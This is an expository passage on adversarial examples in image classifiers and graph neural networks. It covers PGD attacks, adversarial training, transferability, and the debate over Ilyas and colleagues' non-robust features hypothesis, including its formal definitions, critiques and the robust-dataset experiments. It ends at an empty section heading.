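# Non-robust features as an explanation of adversarial examples, in images and in graphs

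## Adversarial examples in images and in graphs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that they could make accurate image classifiers mislabel every picture they tried, using changes a person could hardly see. In one demonstration, they got AlexNet, a leading network of the time, to label a set of photographs as ostriches, though it had classified them all correctly before the changes. Researchers later found the same weakness in models that work on graphs, such as citation networks and social networks, and they still disagree about the cause. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave one influential explanation,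 which attributes the weakness to the training data.

### How to find one in an image

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers that record how bright each pixel is in each colour. The perturbation set contains the changes that an attacker may make to those numbers. Most often, each number may change by at most a fixed amount, ε (epsilon). In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. Other experiments instead limit the ℓ2 length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), which allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest barely change. Both limits are rough substitutes for the requirement that a person would not notice the change.

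Random changes of this size do very little. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues drove one small network to 100% error with changes averaging 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, while random noise of size 0.1 caused it no errors at all. So the attacker needs a direction, and the usual way to get one is to compute it from the model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard method. It repeats one step:

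xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its correct label and θ is the model's weights. The loss L grows as the model's output moves away from y. The sign of its gradient ∇ₓL shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Each step moves every pixel by the same small amount α in the direction that raises it. The projection Π then returns any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to that limit. After seven to a hundred such steps, the model usually mislabels the image. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class replaces y with that class and moves the pixels to lower the loss instead.

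The loss surface has many separate peaks, so PGD could in principle get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and reached nearly the same loss every time. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out a few isolated higher peaks.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. At each training step the program runs PGD against the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the perturbed images right. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over the data, of

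max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y),

where S is the perturbation set and δ is one allowed change. A model that makes this quantity small resists every attack in S, including those that nobody has thought of. It may have no resistance to changes outside S.

Adversarial training gives partial protection. Mądry and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Their network reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Ilyas and colleagues used the same dataset with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Under attack, the accuracy of their standard model, trained on unmodified data, fell from 95.25% to zero. The accuracy of their robust model, trained adversarially, fell from 90.83% to 70.90%.

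### Transferability

PGD needs the model's weights, but the adversarial examples it produces often fool other models whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Szegedy and colleagues observed this property, called transferability, from the start. When they altered images to fool one MNIST network, a second network with smaller layers misclassified 20.3% of them, while larger random noise caused no errors. They also split the training images into two disjoint halves, trained networks on each, and found that a relatively large fraction of the adversarial examples still transferred.

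Adversarial training changes which adversarial examples transfer between models. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with adversarial images made on a second robust network, its accuracy dropped to 64.2%. Images made on a standard network of the same design left it at 86.0%, almost as high as on unmodified images. The robust model seems to depend much less on whatever the attack exploits in standard models.

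### Explanations

Any account of adversarial examples therefore has to cover their transfer as well as their existence. Three earlier explanations get part of the way.

- **Overfitting.** Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that a model which fits its training data too closely can tilt the boundary between classes along a direction in which the images hardly vary, so that the boundary passes very near them at no cost in accuracy.
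- **High dimension.** Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that if the images of a class spread widely enough over a space with very many dimensions, then nearly all of them lie close to the edge of their class, however one draws the boundaries.
- **Local linearity.** Goodfellow and colleagues held that a network behaves almost like a linear function near any given image, so that thousands of tiny pixel changes, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the output.

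Adversarial examples transfer between networks that share no training images. This is evidence against overfitting as the full explanation, since two models should not overfit to the same accidents in different data. If local linearity explained adversarial examples, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same linear piece of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie in different pieces, and that the network bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one. But the fast one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues based on local linearity still works, so a weaker version of the explanation may hold.

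The evidence on high dimension is the most complicated. The theorem assumes spread-out data, and *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proved a related result, that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in a small volume of the space. Real images appear to be. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to a series of resolutions and estimated how much of the space each class fills. The share fell exponentially as resolution rose, so real images don't meet the theorem's assumptions. But attacks still became steadily easier at higher resolution, on both standard and robust models, and the study leaves open whether the data or the networks are responsible. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had earlier tried to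 measure how far the theorems apply to real datasets, and concluded that the geometry they describe is not the only reason for the weakness. Shafahi and colleagues themselves thought that the distribution of the data mattered more than the number of dimensions.

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that image datasets contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on new images but that a small change can reverse. Under this hypothesis, ordinary training reinforces any pattern that raises accuracy, so standard models also rely on these features, and an attack succeeds by reversing them.

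Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, because two models trained on different samples of the same kind of image will pick up many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues allowed that some adversarial examples might instead come from overfitting or a shortage of data.

### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are joined by edges. In Cora, a citation network often used in this research, the nodes are 2,708 research papers and the edges are 5,429 citations between them. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere. Each node also has node attributes, which in Cora are 1,433 numbers that mark which words the paper contains. In node classification, a model receives the whole graph and the classes of a few nodes, and predicts the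 classes of the others. Cora's classes are seven topics, and the usual test supplies 20 labelled papers for each.

The edges help because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. Homophily is this tendency of linked nodes to share a class; heterophily is the opposite tendency, for linked nodes to differ. A graph neural network (GNN) makes use of the links by computing each node's representation from its own attributes and those of its neighbours. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the design that most later attacks take as their target, the graph convolutional network or GCN. One layer of it is

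H' = σ(ÂHW).

H is a table with one row of numbers for each node, and in the first layer those rows are the node attributes. W holds the trained weights, which combine the numbers in each row into new ones in the same way for every node. Â is the adjacency matrix with a link added from every node to itself and with smaller entries for nodes that have many links. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. The function σ usually sets negative numbers to zero. Without it, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. H' is the new table, which goes into the next layer. With two layers, the common choice, a paper's predicted topic depends on the papers it is linked to and on the papers linked to those.

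On Cora, Kipf and Welling's two-layer network classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly. The same network without Â, which used only the words in the papers, classified 55.1% correctly. The gap measures how much predictive information the edges carry and how much damage an attacker might do by changing them.

One false citation affects the GCN's output much more for a paper with few links than for a paper with many. The GCN weights the link between nodes i and j by 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where d is a node's number of links, counting the one to itself. If a paper has two citation links, to papers that have two citation links each, all the weights in its sum are 1/3. Suppose an attacker adds a false citation to a paper from another field that also had two citation links. The new link has weight 1/4, out of a total of about 1.08, so nearly a quarter of what the layer computes for the target comes from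 the wrong field. If the target had started with fifty links of the same kind, the false citation would contribute less than 2%.

### Attacks on graphs

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, distinguished two kinds of attack on a graph. A structure perturbation adds or removes edges, as when a fraudster makes fake friends on a social network. An attribute attack changes the data attached to nodes but not the edges. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, list a third kind, which inserts fake nodes and links them to real ones. The attacker doesn't have to modify the target directly, because a change to a neighbour affects it through Â. Changing edges is more effective than changing attributes, at least for GCNs on citation data. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial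 Examples on Graph Data*, found that changes to attributes alone generally failed to alter the target's predicted class.

The perturbation set has to change as well. An edge is either present or absent, so an attacker can't change every edge slightly, as they can with pixels. The limit is normally a budget Δ, the maximum number of edges the attacker may add or remove. PGD still works after some adaptation, which *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes. During the search, the attack assigns each possible edge change a probability, and the projection keeps the expected number of changes within the budget. At the end, it samples several graphs from these probabilities and keeps the most harmful one that respects Δ.

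Attacks also differ in timing. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the trained model's input at test time, as in all the image attacks above. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data before training. Poisoning attacks are harder to compute, because each candidate change also changes the trained model. They are often more realistic for node classification, because the nodes to classify usually sit in the same graph as the labelled nodes. Zügner and colleagues pointed out that a model trained on that graph is also trained on the attacker's edges.

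A small change is also harder to define for graphs than for images. A person can see that two photographs show the same thing but can't inspect a graph of thousands of nodes by eye. For this reason, Zügner and colleagues thought it insufficient to limit the number of changes, and also required the altered graph to keep a similar distribution of links per node. This requirement makes the change harder to detect but does not guarantee that the target's correct class has stayed the same.

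Even so, attacks on graphs can transfer between models, as attacks on images do, and this transfer was the clue that prompted the 2019 hypothesis. The changes that Zügner and colleagues computed against a simplified GCN also misled other models, including DeepWalk, which learns from random walks along the edges and ignores node attributes. Perhaps these models have all learned the same fragile but predictive patterns from the graph. Or they may share a weakness because they all draw on a node's neighbours, in which case false neighbours would mislead any of them. The question for graphs therefore has two parts. The first is whether GNNs rely on patterns in the edges, or in the graph's spectrum (its patterns sorted by how quickly they vary from node to linked node), that predict the class but that a few edge changes can reverse. The second is whether successful attacks exploit those patterns.

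## What it means for a model to rely on a non-robust feature

Whether a classifier relies on non-robust features depends on what counts as a feature and what counts as relying on one. Ilyas and colleagues gave a formal definition of a feature. They explained what they meant by reliance most clearly a few months later, in replies to critics, some of whom had found that the definition includes functions nobody would call a pattern in the data.

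### The definitions

There are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and inputs x are drawn from the data distribution. A feature is any function f from inputs to numbers. Examples are the brightness of the top-left pixel, the output of a unit deep inside a network, and a measure of how furry the animal in a picture is, if someone can define one. Ilyas and colleagues shift and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, because otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful.

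The usefulness of a feature is the average, over the data, of the label times the feature:

E[ y · f(x) ].

If the two classes are equally common, this average is the ordinary correlation between feature and label. A feature f is ρ-useful if the average is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero. If the average is negative, −f is the useful feature.

Robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has changed every input:

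E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ].

Δ(x) is the perturbation set for the input x, and inf, the infimum, is the lowest value the attacker can give the product. A feature is γ-robustly useful if this second average is at least γ, for some γ above zero. A useful, non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero and robust usefulness below zero. It helps on clean data, but allowed changes to the inputs can reverse its correlation with the label.

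A feature is robust or non-robust only relative to a perturbation set, which people choose. The same function can be robust when each pixel may change by 0.01 and non-robust when each may change by 0.1. The definitions also apply to graphs. For node classification, x can be a node together with the graph around it, and Δ(x) can contain every graph within the attacker's budget of edge changes.

Later work has extended the definition to more than two classes. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) calls a feature for class c non-robust if, after the attack, it correlates with some other class instead. With two classes, this again means that the feature's correlation with the true label has turned negative.

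### Why training for accuracy uses both kinds

In this framework, a classifier multiplies each of its features by a weight, adds the results to a constant b, and predicts the class from the sign of the total:

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) ).

A neural network fits this form, with the outputs of its second-to-last layer as the features and the weights of its last layer as the w_f. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, the simplest of which is −E[ y · (b + Σ w_f f(x)) ]. When the classes are equally common, the term with b averages out, leaving minus the sum, over the features, of each weight times that feature's usefulness. This loss doesn't contain the perturbation set, so at equal weights, two features with a usefulness of 0.5 lower it by the same amount, even if one is the shape of an ear and the other is a faint texture that a change of one brightness step would reverse. Practical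 losses are more complicated, but they don't contain the perturbation set either.

Adversarial training includes the attack in the loss. For a classifier with a single feature and a positive weight w, the loss under attack is −w times the feature's robust usefulness. If the robust usefulness is negative, any positive weight increases the loss. A negative weight also increases it, because the classifier would then get clean inputs wrong, so the best weight is zero. With several features, the attacker has to find one change that works against all of them together, so the loss no longer splits into one term per feature, but it still penalises weight on features that the attacker can reverse.

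### One reliable coordinate and 2,500 weak ones

A construction in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows both effects numerically. Each input is a list of coordinates. The first equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the others is random noise with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small, so it is only weakly correlated with the label. In this example, p = 0.9, η = 0.05, there are 2,500 weak coordinates, and the attacker can change every coordinate by up to 0.1.

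The first coordinate is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The attacker can lower y times the coordinate by 0.1 on every input, which leaves a robust usefulness of 0.7. This never changes the coordinate's sign, so the accuracy stays at 90%.

A single weak coordinate predicts the class hardly better than a coin toss. But the noise in the 2,500 coordinates is independent, so averaging them cancels most of it. The average has a mean of 0.05y and a standard deviation of 1/√2,500 = 0.02, which puts the mean 2.5 standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The sign of the average is therefore right 99.4% of the time. Suppose the attacker moves each weak coordinate by 0.1 towards the wrong class, which is a tenth of the standard deviation of its noise. The mean of the average goes from 0.05y to −0.05y, and the accuracy drops to 0.6%.

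| Feature | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| One weak coordinate | 52% | 48% | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Average of 2,500 weak coordinates | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.93 | −0.93 |

With more weak coordinates, the attack can be smaller. A million of them would reach the same 99.4% accuracy with a mean of 0.0025 each, and a change of 0.005 per coordinate would then reverse the sign of the average. Photographs have many pixels, so something similar may happen in images.

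Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier for this data can be both accurate and robust, however it combines the coordinates. If a classifier's error on clean inputs is at most δ, its accuracy under an attack of size 2η or more is at most δ · p/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 9% accurate under such an attack.

An attacker can take an input of class −1 whose first coordinate is −1 and shift its weak coordinates so that they look like class +1. The attacked input then looks the same as the 10% of clean class +1 inputs whose first coordinate is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy must get most of those clean inputs right, so it must predict +1 for this combination, and it therefore gets the attacked input wrong. More training data would not help it tell the two apart.

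Standard training produces an accurate but fragile classifier. For slightly stronger weak coordinates (a mean of at least 0.08 if there are 2,500 of them), Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard linear classifier, a support vector machine, reaches over 99% accuracy on clean inputs and under 1% on attacked ones. Minimising the loss under attack instead gives a classifier with accuracy p on both, which here would be 90%. They also tested linear classifiers on MNIST digits. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that correlate weakly with the label, while the robust one ignored pixels below a certain level of correlation. A standard classifier trained on only the strongly correlated pixels was robust without adversarial training, and each batch of weaker pixels they added back raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness. The MNIST result is less clear-cut than the theorem,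 though, because some of the weak correlations in a finite dataset will be accidents of the sample.

The trade-off depends on the reliable coordinate being imperfect, which need not be true of every dataset. Ilyas and colleagues drew a two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet standard training produces a fragile one because it also uses a second coordinate that is predictive but brittle.

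Adversarial training can also fail to minimise the loss under attack. It usually alternates between attacking the current model and refitting the model to the attacked data. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, analysed this process for linear classifiers on data like the example above. Suppose the model puts positive weight on a weak coordinate with mean 0.05y. The attacker subtracts 0.1y, so the mean in the attacked data is −0.05y, and the refitted model puts negative weight on the coordinate. The attacker then adds 0.1y, the mean becomes 0.15y, and the weight turns positive again. If there are enough weak coordinates and the attack is more than twice their mean, the weights never stop changing sign, and the model has a substantial share of its weight on non-robust features at every round. Balcan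 and colleagues proved that there is a stable solution, in which neither the attacker nor the model can gain by changing, and that it puts no weight on those features. But the alternating procedure needn't find it. Their analysis assumes that the model refits completely at each round, while real training takes small steps, so it is unclear how much of this happens in deep networks. The result is still a reason not to assume that an adversarially trained network has dropped every non-robust feature.

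The linear example has a counterpart with a small neural network. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) studied a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data whose robust features are strong but sparse and whose non-robust features are weak but dense. They proved that standard training mainly learns the non-robust features and that adversarial training suppresses them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) generates test data in the same way, with non-robust features that are fainter and more numerous than the robust ones. It rightly calls this an approximation of the 2019 definitions, since faintness and number come from the examples and aren't part of the definitions.

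### The shape of the data and the attacker's distance

Ilyas and colleagues worked out a second model, in which the non-robust features come from the shape of the data. Each of the two classes has a Gaussian distribution, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the data spread in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable, and classifies a new input x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates are independent, each coordinate's weight is its mean divided by its variance. A direction in which the data hardly vary can therefore get a very large weight, and a small change along it then changes the output a lot.

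There are two ways to measure the size of a change here. The attacker's limit uses ordinary length, in which all directions count equally. The model in effect uses the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the change along each coordinate by the data's standard deviation in that coordinate. The first theorem gives the cost of the mismatch. The attacker raises the model's loss (the negative log-likelihood of the input under its own class) but pays a penalty for the length of the change, and a constant C sets how heavy the penalty is. The excess loss that the attack causes in d dimensions is

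trace[ ( I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹ )² ] − d,

where I is the identity matrix. The statement of the theorem has the penalty as C times the length, but the proof uses the squared length and drops constant factors, so the formula is best for comparing one covariance with another.

In a two-dimensional example with C = 20, the first dataset has variances of 1.9 and 0.1. The best attack increases an input's distance from its class centre by a fraction 1/(Cσ − 1) along a direction with variance σ. This fraction is 1/37, or about 3%, along the wide direction and 100% along the narrow one, where the distance doubles. The excess loss is 1.027² + 2² − 2, or about 3.05, and nearly all of it comes from the narrow direction. The second dataset has the same total variance, but both variances are 1. The attack increases each distance by 1/19, or about 5%, and the excess loss is about 0.22, roughly one fourteenth as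 large. Ilyas and colleagues proved that for a given total variance, excess loss is always lowest when the variances are equal.

Their second theorem describes what a learner finds if it minimises the loss under attack. It estimates the same centres but a different covariance,

Σ_robust = Σ/2 + I/λ + √( Σ/λ + Σ²/4 ),

where λ gets smaller as the attacker's limit grows. (The proof limits the typical length of the changes and not the length of each one, which comes to the same thing in high dimensions.) For variances of 1.9 and 0.1 and λ = 20, which corresponds to changes of length 0.12 or so, the robust learner uses variances of about 2.0 and 0.19. It treats the narrow direction as nearly twice as variable as it is. If the two class centres are equally far apart along both directions, the narrow one had 19 times the weight of the wide one before, and has about 11 times the weight now.

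The third theorem concerns the classifier's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. Tsipras and colleagues had noticed that the gradients of robust image models look more like the objects in the pictures than those of standard models do. Similarly, in the Gaussian model, a robust classifier's gradient can lie closer to the line joining the class centres. With the numbers above, the largest possible angle between the gradient and this line falls from 64 degrees to 56.

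Ilyas and colleagues equate the mismatch between the two distances with the existence of non-robust features. That seems too strong for the first theorem, because its formula does not include the class means. If both classes had the same mean along the narrow direction, that direction would be useless for telling them apart, but the excess loss would still be 3.05. The theorem measures how much an attacker can disturb the model, but whether the disturbed direction also helps the model classify clean inputs depends on μ.

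### Sensitivity and reliance

A model is sensitive to a quantity if a small change in that quantity changes the model's output. It relies on the quantity if the quantity helps make its predictions on clean inputs correct. In August 2019 the online journal Distill published comments on the paper, and the authors' replies depended on this distinction. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) presents the distinction as two possible worlds.

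In World 1, adversarial examples exploit sensitivity alone. Suppose the data in the earlier example had one more coordinate, which is almost zero on every natural input and unrelated to the label, and a classifier happened to give it a weight of 1,000. This coordinate contributes almost nothing on clean data, and deleting it would not reduce accuracy. But an attacker who changes it by 0.1 in either direction shifts the output by 100, which is enough to outweigh all the other coordinates combined. This is a fault of that classifier, and a better training method might remove it.

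In World 2, the attacker reverses a pattern that makes the classifier more accurate, such as the average of the 2,500 weak coordinates. Without that average, the classifier would have only the first coordinate, and its accuracy would fall from 99.4% to 90%. Fixing bugs, for instance by reducing overfitting, would not help here because there is no bug. To resist the attack, the classifier would have to stop using the average and lose that accuracy.

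Adversarial examples and the drop in accuracy under attack look the same in both worlds. To distinguish the two, Engstrom and colleagues pointed to the result of training a new model on adversarial examples labelled with the attacker's target class, as they did in their 2019 experiments. In World 1, the new model would learn to use the meaningless coordinate and do badly on natural images. In World 2, it would learn a pattern that also works on natural images.

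Ilyas et al. (2019) said they did not mean to present the two worlds as a choice, although the title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* suggests one. They accept that some adversarial examples are bugs, and *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs some deliberately. Ilyas et al. claim that the adversarial examples that standard attacks produce at least partly reverse useful features. They also do not attribute the vulnerability to the dataset alone. An image dataset may contain a predictive but brittle pattern that a given architecture never learns, and a model that doesn't use the pattern can't be attacked through it. Similarly, showing that a citation network contains a fragile pattern that predicts the topics of papers does not show that a GNN relies on it.

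### A feature that is part robust and part useless

The distinction between sensitivity and reliance also exposes a weakness in the definition of a non-robust feature. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked at linear features, which are weighted sums of the pixels. If a is the list of weights and s the standard deviation of the sum over the data, then

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · ‖a‖* / s.

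The dual norm ‖a‖* is the most that a change of size 1 can move the weighted sum. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, ‖a‖* is the sum of the absolute weights. For the average of the 2,500 coordinates, ‖a‖* is 1 and s is about 0.054, so the penalty is 0.1/0.054, or 1.86. The robust usefulness is then 0.93 − 1.86 = −0.93, as in the table.

Goh then measured both terms for CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. He used the singular vectors of the data as features, which are a standard set of patterns ordered by how much the images vary along each. The fine-grained patterns were less robust and less useful than the coarse ones, and no single pattern was clearly both useful and non-robust. He could only get such features by combining patterns. One way was to add up many weak, non-robust ones, as Tsipras and colleagues had done.

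The other way was to mix one robust, useful pattern with one brittle, useless pattern, and the definition doesn't distinguish the result from the first kind. Take the reliable coordinate from the example, with its usefulness of 0.8. Add a coordinate z that is unrelated to the label and hardly varies, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Rescaled to variance 1, z moves by 10 when the attacker changes it by 0.1. Now define a feature as 0.99 times the reliable coordinate plus 0.14 times the rescaled z. Its usefulness is 0.99 × 0.8, or 0.79. Its robust usefulness is 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.14 × 10, or −0.71. By the definition, this is a useful, non-robust feature, and a strong one. Yet all of its usefulness comes from the reliable coordinate, while z makes it fragile. A model that used this feature would be in World 1, and removing z would repair the model without making it less useful.

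Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point about the definition, which a remark in their paper acknowledges, but replied that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the explanation. If an attack reversed only z, the adversarial example would still contain the reliable coordinate of the original class. A new model trained on these examples, with each original class relabelled as a fixed other class, would learn to connect the reliable coordinate with the wrong class and would then fail on clean images. The models they trained this way did better than that. Goh had noticed this too and found it surprising. He considered finding a definition that separates the two kinds of feature an open problem, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed that it was a direction for future research. For now, the claim that image models rely on non-robust features rests more on the experiments than on the formal framework.

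### Does every dataset have non-robust features?

Nakkiran called the definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous". He argued that every distribution has non-robust features under this definition, so we learn nothing about the data by finding one. He also argued that for every robust feature f there is a non-robust feature f′ that takes the same values on the data.

We can easily construct an f′ for image files. Pixel values in an ordinary file are multiples of 1/255. Let f′(x) equal f(x) if every pixel of x is a multiple of 1/255, and −f(x) otherwise. Then f and f′ agree on all the data and are equally useful, but an attacker can flip the sign of f′ by changing one pixel by a thousandth. This fragility comes from how we constructed f′, not from the images. The problem is that the definition allows any function, including those whose behaviour away from the data is arbitrary.

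The authors' replies don't answer this charge directly, but they come closest in saying that a model won't necessarily learn a non-robust feature just because the data admit one. If that is the answer, then the interesting claim is about the functions that trained models compute, and the definition of a non-robust feature needs to be restricted to those functions. The original paper could accommodate this restriction, since it defines a classifier by the set of features it has learned, but its definition of a non-robust feature doesn't refer to that set.

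Later papers have tried to narrow the definition. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) counts only features that correlate statistically with the data distribution, and classifies adversarial examples that use no such feature as adversarial bugs. This narrower definition deals with World 1, but not with Nakkiran's f′, which correlates with the labels exactly as well as f does.

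Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, derived the features from the model instead. An extremely wide network, trained in very small steps, makes the same predictions as a simpler method that compares a new image with every training image. This method measures similarity with the neural tangent kernel, which depends on the network's architecture but not on its trained weights. Splitting the matrix of similarities between training images into its eigenvectors also splits the network's prediction into a sum of functions. Those functions are the features, so an invented function like f′ doesn't count as one.

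Tsilivis and Kempe also replaced correlation with accuracy. A feature is useful if its sign predicts the label better than always guessing the more common class, and non-robust if an attack reduces its accuracy to zero or nearly zero. On CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and planes, they found that some features were both useful and non-robust. The robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues, which means that a wide network learns them first, and the leading features were similar across architectures. Classifying with only the robust features of a standard model did not produce a robust classifier, so adversarial training must do more than discard the non-robust ones. When they followed networks of ordinary width through adversarial training, the kernel itself changed, and the networks learned new robust features and gave robust features more weight. This change limits the approach, because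 the fixed list of features exists only for the extremely wide networks of the theory.

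## Training on rebuilt image datasets

In their 2019 paper, Ilyas and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether image models rely on non-robust features. In both, they rebuilt the training images, trained a new model on them in the ordinary way, and tested it on unmodified test images. In the first, they tried to remove the non-robust features, to see whether the new model would be harder to attack. In the second, they tried to make the non-robust features the only helpful ones, to see whether the new model would still be accurate.

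### The robust dataset

Nobody can edit the features of a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a stand-in. They treated the numbers in its last hidden layer as the robust features. Write g(x) for the list of numbers that image x produces there. They built each new training image in four steps:

1. Take a training image x with its label, for instance a frog.
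2. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class, for instance a truck.
3. Change the pixels of the truck picture by gradient descent so that its list g comes as close as possible to g(x). On CIFAR-10 they ran 1,000 steps.
4. Add the result to the new dataset with the label "frog".

They chose the starting image at random so that anything left over from it, such as texture from the truck picture that survives step 3, would appear equally often under every label and so would not predict the label. The procedure assumes that matching g leaves all other features alone, which they could not check directly. As a control, they repeated it using g from a standard model. They also built versions that start from random noise instead of a photograph.

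The table gives the accuracy of the resulting models on the CIFAR-10 test set, without an attack and under PGD with two ℓ2 limits.

| Training | Clean | Attacked, limit 0.25 | Attacked, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Robust dataset, started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
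| Control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Control dataset, started from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Training on the robust dataset used no adversarial examples, yet the resulting model classified about 48% of attacked images correctly at the smaller limit, compared with 4.49% for the standard model. The control shows that rebuilding images alone does not produce this effect. Networks with other architectures showed the same pattern.

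The new model is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. To explain part of the gap, Ilyas and colleagues attacked the new model at the smaller limit on three sets of images. It classified 77.33% correctly on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62.49% on similarly rebuilt test images, and about 48% on the ordinary test images. So some of the robustness did not carry over to new images, and some was lost because ordinary photographs differ from rebuilt ones.

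Some explanations imply that one ingredient of standard training, such as batch normalisation or stochastic gradient descent, makes a model vulnerable whatever the data. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the robust dataset is a counterexample, because a model trained on it with all those ingredients was still fairly robust.

### Stronger attacks on the new models

That conclusion holds only if the models are as robust as they appear under PGD. Ilyas and colleagues tried up to 2,500 PGD steps and a second attack with a different loss function, and accuracy never fell by more than two points. But Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, trained four kinds of network on the public version of the robust dataset and also tested them with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. With perturbations limited to an ℓ2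 norm of about 0.5, a small convolutional network classified 63.73% of images correctly under PGD and 0.47% under AutoAttack. VGG11, the most accurate of the four under AutoAttack, went from 47.49% to 6.94%.

The reason seems to be overconfidence. If a network gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, the loss stays close to zero when the pixels change slightly, so the gradient nearly vanishes and PGD has no useful direction to follow. Other attacks still find adversarial examples nearby. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the small network classified 60.02% of images correctly against the AutoAttack component that uses the ordinary loss, but only 0.07% against the one that searches at random. Tsilivis and colleagues did not see this overconfidence in an adversarially trained network.

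The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. Tsilivis and colleagues trained smaller networks with a different optimiser and picked the learning rate that gave the best accuracy under attack, which may have favoured networks whose gradients vanish. The second loss function in the 2019 tests should also still work on an overconfident network. Some robustness remained under AutoAttack at half the limit, where VGG11 kept 26.33% accuracy.

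Crawford and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the original ResNet-50 design, using PGD attacks that limit how much each pixel can change. With a limit of 3/255, their model classified 42.2% of images correctly, compared with 3.7% for a standard model. With a limit of 8/255, it classified 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained model. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the robust dataset. Rebuilding the data seems to make a model harder to fool with very small changes, but it does not make the model reliably robust, and the counterexample that Engstrom and colleagues had in mind is weaker than it looked in 2019.

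### The relabelling test

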